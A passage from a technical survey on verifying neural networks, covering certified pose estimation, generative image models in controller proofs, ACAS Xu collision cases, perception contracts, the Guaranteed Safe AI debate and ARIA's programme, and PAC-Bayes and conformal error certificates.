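The guarantee also covers images with up to n wrong pixels, but the bound grows by N·√n. For the sign, 10,000 wrong pixels out of 307,200 would add 16.5 millimetres. The wrong pixels can be anywhere, including in one clump along the edge of the sign. Flipping pixels changed the ground truth for the handwritten digits, but it can't here, because the camera's position doesn't depend on the image.

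This budget can cover small differences between the model and a real camera. In full-resolution images, the corners of the modelled sign were up to about 3 pixels away from where the real camera recorded them. A large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting can exceed the budget, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

Other objects in view need separate treatment. Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the permitted poses into cells and, for each cell, overlay all the images the target could produce from that cell to form a mask. The system blacks out everything outside the mask, estimates the pose from what remains, and searches near that estimate for a pose whose generated image matches. If no other object reaches into the mask for the correct cell, the theorem guarantees a single answer within the error bound. If another object does reach into the mask but stays within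 the pixel budget, the system may return several candidate poses. The theorem then guarantees only that one of them is within the bound, and the user has to find out which. Both guarantees depend on the same C, because the masks come from a grid of poses that is supposed to be fine enough to miss no image.

The real-world test used an event camera, which records brightness changes at each pixel instead of whole pictures. Software combined these changes into 1,320 black-and-white frames of the runway markings among other objects, and a motion-capture system measured the true pose. The paper shows the estimated pose and error for 12 of the frames and describes these results as within the certified bounds.

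This is weak evidence for the bound. The camera's position varied by only 0.2 metres in each of two directions, while the bound for the runway markings in the earlier experiment was about 2 metres. With a bound that large, any estimate inside the test region would have passed. The test used 27 smaller cells, which might have much tighter bounds, but the paper doesn't give them. Its conclusion that all errors stayed within the certified bounds applies to synthetic images, which came from the same geometric model as the bounds.

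### Cameras that a network imitates

Unlike a road sign, asphalt with skid marks in changing light has no technical drawing, so researchers train a second neural network to produce images of such scenes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple rule converts both estimates into a steering angle.

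Their image model is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, produces images, and another tries to distinguish them from the training images. Each improves by competing with the other. The generator G receives the state s and two extra numbers z, which are meant to cover whatever else varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. In Yang and Rinard's terms, the observation process is

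g(s) = {G(s, z) : z in Z}

where Z is the permitted range of the extra numbers. Connecting the generator to the steering network produces one large network with four inputs, where the steering network alone had 128 pixels. A verifier can bound the steering angle for each of 16,384 small regions of position and heading. Katz and colleagues then followed the aircraft's movement from region to region and proved that it stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error.

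The proof holds for every image that the generator can produce, but it doesn't cover camera images that the generator can't produce. If the generator also produces images that no camera would deliver, the verifier may find failures that can't happen.

Katz and colleagues ran into both problems. One of their generators produced only images taken between two dashes of the centreline. They discarded it because a proof based on it would have left out large parts of the runway. In their first verification results, they noticed that the generator they kept often produced strange artefacts when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range. They cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. This is reasonable if all the removed images are unrealistic. But trimming a generator after seeing where verification is difficult can also remove difficult images that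 are real, so the trimmed version needs a new check.

### Checking the generator

Katz and colleagues propose such a check, which they call a recall metric. For each training image, a verifier searches for the closest image the generator can produce. The metric is the share of training images with a match within a chosen distance, where a distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black. Using the shorter range of ±0.8 hardly lowered the metric.

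With more information, distances of this kind could become part of the guarantee. If every real image lies within r of a generated image for the same state, and the steering angle changes by at most K per unit of distance between images, then the generator's errors change the steering angle by at most K·r. However, the recall metric gives r only for the images used to compute it. These were 10,000 flight-simulator images that the generator had also trained on, showing 200 metres of one runway, with no rain, dusk or other airports.

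The generator in the proof is also several steps away from the real runway. The simulator imitates the runway, a large GAN imitates the simulator, and a smaller network imitates the GAN because the verifier couldn't handle the GAN itself. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list this replacement among the simplifications that made the proof feasible. Another was to shrink the camera's images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey. This doesn't make the proof less accurate, because the steering network does receive the small images, but it means that the proof is about an aircraft that steers using very little visual detail.

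Another check compares the controller's reactions to the images instead of the images themselves. Katz and colleagues gave the steering network simulator images and generated images of the same states, and its estimates were similarly scattered for both. They also simulated nine taxi runs with each kind of image, and the paths looked alike. Although this check still compares only samples, it is closer to what matters, because a difference between images is harmless if the controller doesn't react to it.

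A GAN's extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather or lighting a given range covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses a generator in which each extra number is a physical quantity, such as one that describes the lighting. An engineer can then read the range as a list of conditions and judge whether it includes those where the system will be used.

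Their generator's images also resemble the simulator's more closely. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, on frames the generator had not trained on. For the runway, it scored 0.904, against 0.849 for the small network that Katz and colleagues used. For colour images of a car braking in front of an obstacle, it scored 0.823, while a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters scored 0.489. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the GANs for the braking scene got the average brightness right but lost the structure of the scene.

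That finding affects how much we can rely on the existing proofs. Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 regions of the grey version of the braking problem, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues had left open. This result relies on a GAN with a similarity of 0.449. For the colour version, which uses the better generator, they have so far settled about 82% of the regions. To do this, they replaced the network that estimates the distance to the obstacle with one that is easier to verify. The new network's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original design.

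Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested it only on simulated frames, and they propose training on real camera data as a next step. Testing on real frames would show whether the similarity holds outside the simulator. But a similarity score is an average over the collected frames, and the proof needs a limit on the difference for every image the camera can deliver.

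## From a correct output to a safe system in a new environment

A bound on a camera-based neural network's error covers one image at a time. In a closed loop, the network's outputs affect its later inputs, so a collision results from a whole sequence of outputs. Proving that each output meets some condition doesn't show whether the sequence is safe.

### Turning without getting out of the way

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed good advice for every situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table using about a thousandth of the storage. Every second, one network receives the distance to an intruder, two angles and two speeds, and advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach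 the same altitude determine which network runs. These networks are an early prototype, so findings about them don't apply to later versions of ACAS Xu.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and used this prototype as its case study. Each property it proved concerns a single output. One requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and another requires a strong right turn if a nearby intruder approaches from the left.

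A network could satisfy the first property at every moment and still let the aircraft hit the intruder. Suppose it commands a strong left turn for one second, then alternates between strong right and strong left turns of two seconds each. A strong turn changes the heading by 3° per second, so the aircraft never points more than 3° away from its original course. At 800 feet per second, it stays within about 42 feet of its original line, which is too small a change to prevent a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet, if the aircraft started on a collision course.

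### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whether the two aircraft always stay at least 500 feet apart when at the same altitude, which is what passengers and pilots care about. They made the networks' task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision under these conditions can't be caused by a noisy sensor or a slow pilot.

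Their method works backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small regions according to position, speeds, heading and previous advice. The first attempt used 1.27 million regions.
2. For one region, calculate the exact set of states one second earlier from which a given command leads into it.
3. Round these states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only the states in which the network really gives that command.
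4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no path leads to this collision. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

Step 3 runs the network without analysing its inner layers, so the method works for networks of any size or type. However, a successful proof covers only a modified version of the system, which rounds its inputs before the network receives them.

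Bak and Tran could not prove the system safe over its full operating range, because the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed such cases on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In the most worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into it. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°, which both describe the same direction. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

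They then looked for a narrower range in which the system is safe. They proved that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, while the full range starts at 100 feet per second. Just below the proved range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks again produced a collision.

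The problem could be fixed by flying the rounded system, which the proof covers. Bak and Tran suggest this for certification and expect the rounding to reduce performance only slightly. It would not help at lower speeds, where the rounded system also allows collisions. There, they suggest either activating the system at a greater distance, which would probably require retraining the networks, or adding an instruction not to turn.

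Random simulation finds some of the collisions but misses the extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft and the intruder at the same altitude. An average batch contained 17 collisions, mostly between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In these 150 million encounters, the aircraft never collided while flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882. When the two started at different altitudes, simulation found about seven collisions in another 150 million encounters.

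Unlike the search, simulation can estimate how likely a near collision is. In an earlier evaluation that included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, the probability was about 1 in 10,000. A regulator needs such a figure to judge whether aircraft are safer with the system than without it, because the system could prevent many collisions and still cause a few, as it did when it turned the aircraft back towards the intruder.

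The idealised environment model was good enough to show that the system was unsafe, because a system that fails with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder needs repair whatever the real conditions are. Proving safety requires a much more realistic model, since even a complete proof for intruders that fly straight would not cover one that turns. An earlier proof for a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, could allow for sensor error and pilot delay, but it fixed both aircraft's speeds and still took 227 processor hours.

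### How much error a controller can tolerate

ACAS Xu receives distances and speeds as numbers, but a car that steers by camera needs a network to estimate the car's position from images. A proof about the car's controller has to allow for errors in that estimate. A **perception contract** is a bound on the estimator's error that is small enough for such a proof to succeed.

Let y be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres. The car has to stay within 0.5 metres of the centre. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, and wind moves the car by up to 0.1 metres. If the estimate is wrong by at most b, then

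|next y| ≤ 0.5·|y| + 0.5·b + 0.1

If the car's offset is at most 0.5 metres, its next offset is at most 0.35 + 0.5·b. The next offset therefore stays within 0.5 metres if b is at most 0.3, and the same argument applies at every later step. The contract is therefore that the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres. Any estimator that meets it keeps the car in its lane indefinitely, whatever kind of network it uses.

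The tolerable error depends on the controller. One that corrects only a fifth of the estimated offset gives a bound of 0.5 + 0.2·b, so it would need a perfect estimate. Yang and Rinard's proved bound for their simulated road camera, about 63 centimetres, is too large for either controller. Their bound was below 13 centimetres in 99% of camera positions, which would satisfy the first contract, but the wind could push the car into one of the remaining 1% of positions.

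The two halves of such an argument rest on different kinds of evidence. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls the first half conformance, meaning that the contract contains the estimator's behaviour in at least part of the relevant environments. The second half is that the contract keeps the closed loop safe. Researchers have proved this rigorously for lane keeping and automated landing, but they check conformance with data because the path from scene to estimate is too complicated to analyse. The safety proof therefore depends on the assumption that the estimator behaves as it did in the data.

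A contract can also help find the conditions in which a system should not operate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, developed an algorithm that adjusts a contract using data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The analysis gives the states and environments in which each can operate safely, and can uncover dangerous conditions such as a sun low on the horizon.

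### Ranges of probabilities

A fixed error bound is of little use when an estimator is usually accurate but occasionally far off, because the bound must cover the rare large errors as if they could occur at every step. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the frequency of errors, and also examines whether the guarantee still holds in a new environment.

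Their method starts by dividing the possible states into tiles. In each tile, they collect many estimates and count how often each size of error occurs. Suppose the estimator was accurate in 180 of 200 images from one tile. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the true rate between about 85% and 94%, and the model uses this whole range instead of the single figure of 90%. A model that describes movement between tiles with such ranges is called an interval Markov decision process.

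A program called a model checker then computes the lowest probability of success that the model allows. Suppose the car has to cross three such tiles, and one inaccurate estimate makes it fail. The observed rate would give a probability of success of 0.9³, or 73%. The model checker uses the bottom of each range and gets 0.85³, or 61%. Different exact positions within a tile can lead to different next tiles, so the model checker also uses the least favourable of those.

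In the last step, Peper and colleagues treat all possible error rates as equally likely, then update these probabilities with data from the new environment. They then calculate the probability that the rates lie within the old ranges. If the estimator is again accurate in 180 of 200 images, the probability that its accuracy rate is between 85% and 94% is about 96%. If it is accurate in only 150, that probability is close to zero.

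Three numbers describe the result:

- α is the probability that an unlucky sample produced ranges that miss the true error rates.
- β is the highest probability of failure that the model allows.
- γ is the remaining doubt about whether the new environment fits the model.

In the original environment, the guarantee is that each run succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β, unless our sample was unlucky, which has a probability of at most α. In the new environment, the guarantee is that, given what we have seen there, we are 1 − γ sure that each run succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β. The second guarantee omits α because the ranges are now fixed and only whether the new environment fits them matters. If it doesn't, runs may still succeed, but the guarantee no longer gives a minimum probability of success.

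A smaller α widens the ranges. A new environment then fits within them more easily, but the ranges also include worse cases, which lowers the probability of success that the model checker can guarantee.

### Two case studies

The first test used a simulated agent in a square area 12 units wide. The agent had to come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in under 100 steps without hitting the barriers at the far edges. It knew its own position but received noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 69% when the agent started from the corner at (0, 0) and 84% when it started from (7.5, 7.5).

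These guarantees are conservative. In new runs with the same noise, the agent reached the waypoint every time. Peper and colleagues then added a constant error to the estimates to simulate a changed environment. In the model used for this comparison, the guaranteed probability of success was 58%.

| Constant error added | Successful runs | Confidence that the environment fits (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
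| 0 (four tests) | 100% | 65–78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The method gave zero confidence in all ten changed environments, including the three in the table, and substantial confidence in the unchanged one. But Peper and colleagues left out all environments with errors between 0 and 2.45 because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model. The test therefore shows that the method can distinguish an unchanged environment from a badly changed one, but it doesn't cover moderate changes, where an engineer would most need help.

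The guaranteed probability of success also depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1.0 wide to 69.5% at 0.75 and 99.98% at 0.5. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, which used the same tile size and α but stayed between 69% and 84%.

The second test was the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. With 1,008 tiles and 100 images for each, the model checker guaranteed a 99.91% probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps from starting points such as position 0.2 at the benchmark's top speed of 0.07. The goal is a short way off, at 0.45. By the benchmark's standard equations, the car reaches it from there in four steps even if it accelerates in the wrong direction throughout,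 so the guarantee hardly depends on the vision network. A start from the bottom of the valley would test the network properly, but the study reports no guarantee for one, and no test of the mountain car in a changed environment.

### What γ leaves out

The reported values of γ don't support the guarantee as Peper and colleagues state it. The theorem requires the whole new system to fit the model, but they calculate the fit separately for each tile and report the median. They chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise bring the result close to zero. A median of 78% means that half of the tiles have a fit of 78% or less. If a route crosses ten tiles and each has an independent 78% probability of fitting, the probability that all ten fit is about 8%. The median is a useful warning signal, as the table shows, but it is not the probability that the guarantee holds.

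The calculation of α has a similar gap. The algorithm sets each tile's ranges to hold with 95% confidence for that tile alone, so across 576 tiles, up to 29 on average could have wrong ranges. Dividing α by the number of tiles would close this gap, but it would also widen the ranges and lower the guaranteed probability of success.

Both problems get worse as the number of tiles grows, and realistic systems need many more tiles than these two examples. Peper and colleagues name scale as the method's main limitation. They suggest using larger tiles where little detail is needed and concentrating validation data on the states that matter most for safety.

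### Guaranteed Safe AI

A much more ambitious proposal applies the same ingredients to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- an environment model, which they call a world model, that describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world
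- a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model

The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without an environment model one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, when the aim is usually to verify how outcomes relate to inputs. In ACAS Xu, for example, the network's command to turn is an output, and the aircraft not colliding is an outcome.

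The definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues requires the model to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. They rank possible models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for every behaviour in the set, because people are too complex to model exactly.

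Specifications vary just as widely in how hard they are to write. Engineers can already write one for a drone that must stay within a given region. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes the most direct objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the proposal leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the environment model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. He cites a proposal that machines for making DNA should first prove each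 sequence safe for humans. This would be hard to model because biologists don't yet know what much of the material in human cells does.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post by Andrew Dickson, adds that even with complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology, a prover would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and gave three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

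(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. A system that makes one decision per second for a year would need an ε of about 3 in 10 billion to keep the figure at 99%. The formula is correct, but ε has to come from evidence about the world, and Hatfield-Dodds says that collecting that evidence is the work that remains. Peper and colleagues' γ is an attempt at this kind of measurement, which was already difficult with 576 tiles.

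The second reply is that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan can succeed with a model that is right only about the plan's own steps, while a safety proof needs a model that is right about everything the system might do. The dangerous system's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, in a form nobody can audit.

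Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of the three replies, because other people can check explicit assumptions for mistakes. Bak and Tran listed theirs, so a reader could see at once that they didn't cover turning intruders. But stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and neither does a good average score for a learned model. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed 163 works and concluded that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because an error in observation, memory or planning can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates.

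Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, also replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that proofs are feasible. He added that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws that govern ordinary life, and that engineering disciplines have reliable models based on those laws. Another commenter accepted that programmers could prove that a program behaves as intended, but doubted that they could prove it harmless to everything else. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe that server, its bug and every other system the program might reach.

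Omohundro then described a narrower aim: protecting software, hardware and cryptography against attacks by AI. This position is much stronger because the designers of a cryptographic device can specify exactly what must not leak and choose a design that makes the proof manageable. The proof then covers that device, but not what an AI system might do elsewhere.

### What the main programme had delivered by late 2026

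The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple originally directed the programme, which set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs against an environment model and a specification. The planned uses included power grids, clinical trials and telecommunication networks.

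The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had stopped an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, gives another reason, which is that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely.

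Most of the published output so far is groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory projects, some already finished, which are meant to produce a common mathematical language for environment models, specifications and proofs. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes, and was developing applications with industrial partners. In early December 2026, ARIA was still inviting proposals for verified security software on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page and had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call. None of these accounts describes an AI system that controls something physical in regular operation under the kind of guarantee the programme first set out to demonstrate, though the programme runs until the end of 2027.

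Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal proofs have already worked there. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components, including one in a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. But success with software would be limited evidence for the original proposal. Engineers can describe exactly the code and hardware that determine a program's behaviour, but they have no such description of patients in a clinical trial or drivers on a road.

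In the thesis, Ammann accepts part of the critics' argument, writing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People then have to examine these carefully, so the thesis includes tools that help them find hidden assumptions, and monitors that check during operation whether new observations are consistent with the environment model.

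## What samples from operation can certify

Engineers who have no equation or image model of the environment can still compute a statistical certificate from a sample of real cases and the correct answer to each. The certificate bounds how often the network is wrong, but it doesn't limit the size of an error or identify the inputs on which errors occur.

### A test without failures

Let p be the probability that the network is wrong on a randomly drawn case. The probability that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be below δ. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

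p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 3,000 tests without a failure give p ≤ 0.001. If p were higher, fewer than one in twenty such test series would be free of failures. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the same bound to about 4,740.

Showing this way that a network fails at most once in a billion tests takes three billion tests without a failure, and the count restarts if the network is retrained. At one test per second, that is 95 years. If the target is one failure per billion hours of driving, a fleet of 10,000 cars would have to drive day and night for 34 years without a failure.

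The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases are video frames from 30 drives, and the network gets either all or none of the frames in a drive right. The engineer then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 10%. Wrong labels weaken the result too. If the labelling process accepts a wrong answer in up to 0.5% of cases, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Choosing a network by its test results weakens the bound further. If engineers test 20 versions on the same 3,000 cases and ship one that had no failures, that version may just have been lucky. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and raises the bound to ln(20/0.05)/3,000, or 0.2%. Training selects from far more than 20 networks, so a low training error proves nothing until the bound accounts for that selection.

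### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds do account for it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The shares of δ don't have to be equal. Before looking at the data, we choose a **prior** P, which assigns a probability P(h) to each possible network h, and we give h the share δ·P(h). If h then makes no mistake on n cases, its true error is at most

(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n

A network that was likely under the prior gets a small penalty, and an unlikely one gets a large penalty.

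Weights are continuous, so a continuous prior P gives any single network probability zero. The theory therefore certifies a distribution of networks, the **posterior** Q. The certified predictor draws new weights from Q for every input. The penalty is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as training moves Q away from P.

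Let r̂ be the empirical risk, which is Q's average error on the n cases, and let r be the true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every Q satisfies

kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n

The lower-case kl compares two error rates:

kl(a ‖ b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The largest r that satisfies the inequality is the risk certificate. The prior must not depend on the n cases, but the posterior may.

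The penalty adds up quickly in a large network. Suppose the prior gives each of a million weights a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, and training shifts the centre of each curve by 0.003. Each weight adds (0.003/0.03)²/2 = 0.005 to the divergence, for a total of 5,000. With 60,000 cases, the right-hand side is about 0.083. If the network is wrong on 2% of those cases, the certified upper bound on its error rate is about 13%.

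### Training and certifying with the same data

Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, training can search for the Q with the lowest bound. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, did this with a slightly looser version that can be written out. If K is the right-hand side of the inequality, then

r ≤ (√(r̂ + K/2) + √(K/2))²

Each training step draws a set of weights, calculates this expression on a batch of data, and adjusts the centre and spread of every weight to lower the expression's value. The error rate changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so training uses a smooth substitute. After training, 150,000 draws from Q give an estimate of the error rate itself, and the original inequality converts that estimate into the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call the approach self-certified learning because it needs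 no separate test set.

With a prior centred on random weights, a small convolutional network for the MNIST digits had a certificate of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. Training the centre of the prior on half of the data and computing the certificate on the other half reduced the certificate to 1.6% and the test error to 1.0%. For a 15-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a prior trained on 70% of the data, the best certificate was 16.7% and the test error 14.8%.

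Most of this improvement came from ordinary training. The networks at the centres of the two trained priors already had test errors of 1.0% and 14.9%. The CIFAR-10 prior had not used the remaining 15,000 images, so these could have served as a plain test set. For a fixed network and separate test data, the KL term disappears:

kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

If the prior's central network was also wrong on 14.9% of those 15,000 images, this bound is about 15.7% at the same confidence, lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) likewise treats trained priors on CIFAR-10 as a train-test split with added complexity. Without trained priors, its best certificates were 31.5% on MNIST and about 74% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is almost the same as the 2020 figure for a similar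 network.

The case for self-certification is strongest when data are scarce. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) progressively shrank four datasets. On the smallest versions of two of them, with fewer than 100 cases, plain test bounds on the error rose to between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% on one and 50% on the other. But the plain tests used only a tenth of the data, and with nine test cases even a perfect score can't certify an error below 31%. The PAC-Bayes method kept 20% to 50% of the data out of the prior's training. A plain test on half of 92 cases would certify an error of 7% if the network made no mistakes, so much of the difference probably comes from the size of the test set. The paper also cites an earlier study on synthetic data, which found that PAC-Bayes bounds could at best match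 test bounds.

### The tightest certificates of 2026

The penalty is also small when the trained part of a model can be described in few bits. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges, which are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They start with a published judge, freeze its weights, and train a tiny correction. Their prior assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−b) to a correction that takes b bits to write down, so the penalty is about b·ln 2. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest correction took about 80 bits.

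*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out data instead. Its tightest results are for a classifier that gives an image the most common label among the nearest labelled examples. The classifier compares images using features from DINOv2, a frozen network trained on other data. The certificate is a plain held-out test with a small correction for having tried several numbers of neighbours.

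| Source | Data | Measured error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | Egida, 792 labelled responses | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| Lamb and colleagues | BeaverTails, 300,567 labelled responses | 16.2% | 16.9% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 20.9% | 23.1% |

The BeaverTails certificate is close to the measured error, but getting it made the judge less accurate than an ordinary correction of the same model, which had an error of 14.1%. Ordinary corrections take between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe, and the PAC-Bayes bounds on their error were all 100%. But if the ordinary correction kept its accuracy when trained on 90% of the data, testing it on the other 30,000 cases would certify an error of at most about 14.6%. Even on Egida, Lamb and colleagues found that a held-out test gave a tighter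 bound than their method once they set aside about 10% of the training data, or some 80 cases. Their method is therefore most useful when an engineer can't hold out even that many cases.

Certificates can also use new inputs without labels. If network f gives a wrong answer, then either a simpler model h is wrong too, or f and h disagree. Hence

error of f ≤ error of h + rate of disagreement

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (*Bound to Disagree*, 2026) choose a second predictor h that already has a good certificate and measure how often the network disagrees with it on unlabelled inputs. Göring and colleagues add up three such terms to certify networks trained from scratch. They certify an error of at most 12.4% for one network on CIFAR-10, and for another the certificate was 8 percentage points above the test error. With 10,000 labelled test images, an ordinary test measures a 5% error rate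 to within about half a percentage point, so the disagreement method is useful only if labels are much harder to get than inputs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of bounding the error of a single answer.

A tester can take 999 labelled cases that the network was not trained on and score each as 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct class. The 950th smallest score is the threshold. For a new input, the tester scores each class as 1 minus its probability and returns every class whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct class is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so the returned set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 95%.

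This 95% is an average over new inputs and over possible draws of the 999 calibration cases, so it may not hold for a particular image. For example, if one image in ten is taken at night, the average is 95% when the prediction sets contain the right answer for every daytime image but only half of the night images. A poor network can also meet the guarantee by returning sets with too many classes to be useful.

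### Proof in one region, samples in the rest

A proof can cover part of the input space and a sample the rest. The total error is the sum of two products:

error = P(inside)·(error inside) + P(outside)·(error outside)

If a verifier has proved the network correct throughout a region, the error rate there is zero. If at least 90% of real inputs fall in that region and the error rate elsewhere is at most 5%, the overall error rate is at most 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

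The proof gives only the zero, and the 90% and the 5% must be estimated from samples. The zero also requires a proof that the network's output is correct. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) proposes using regions around labelled test points, but the true class may change within such a region, as it did for the altered digits.

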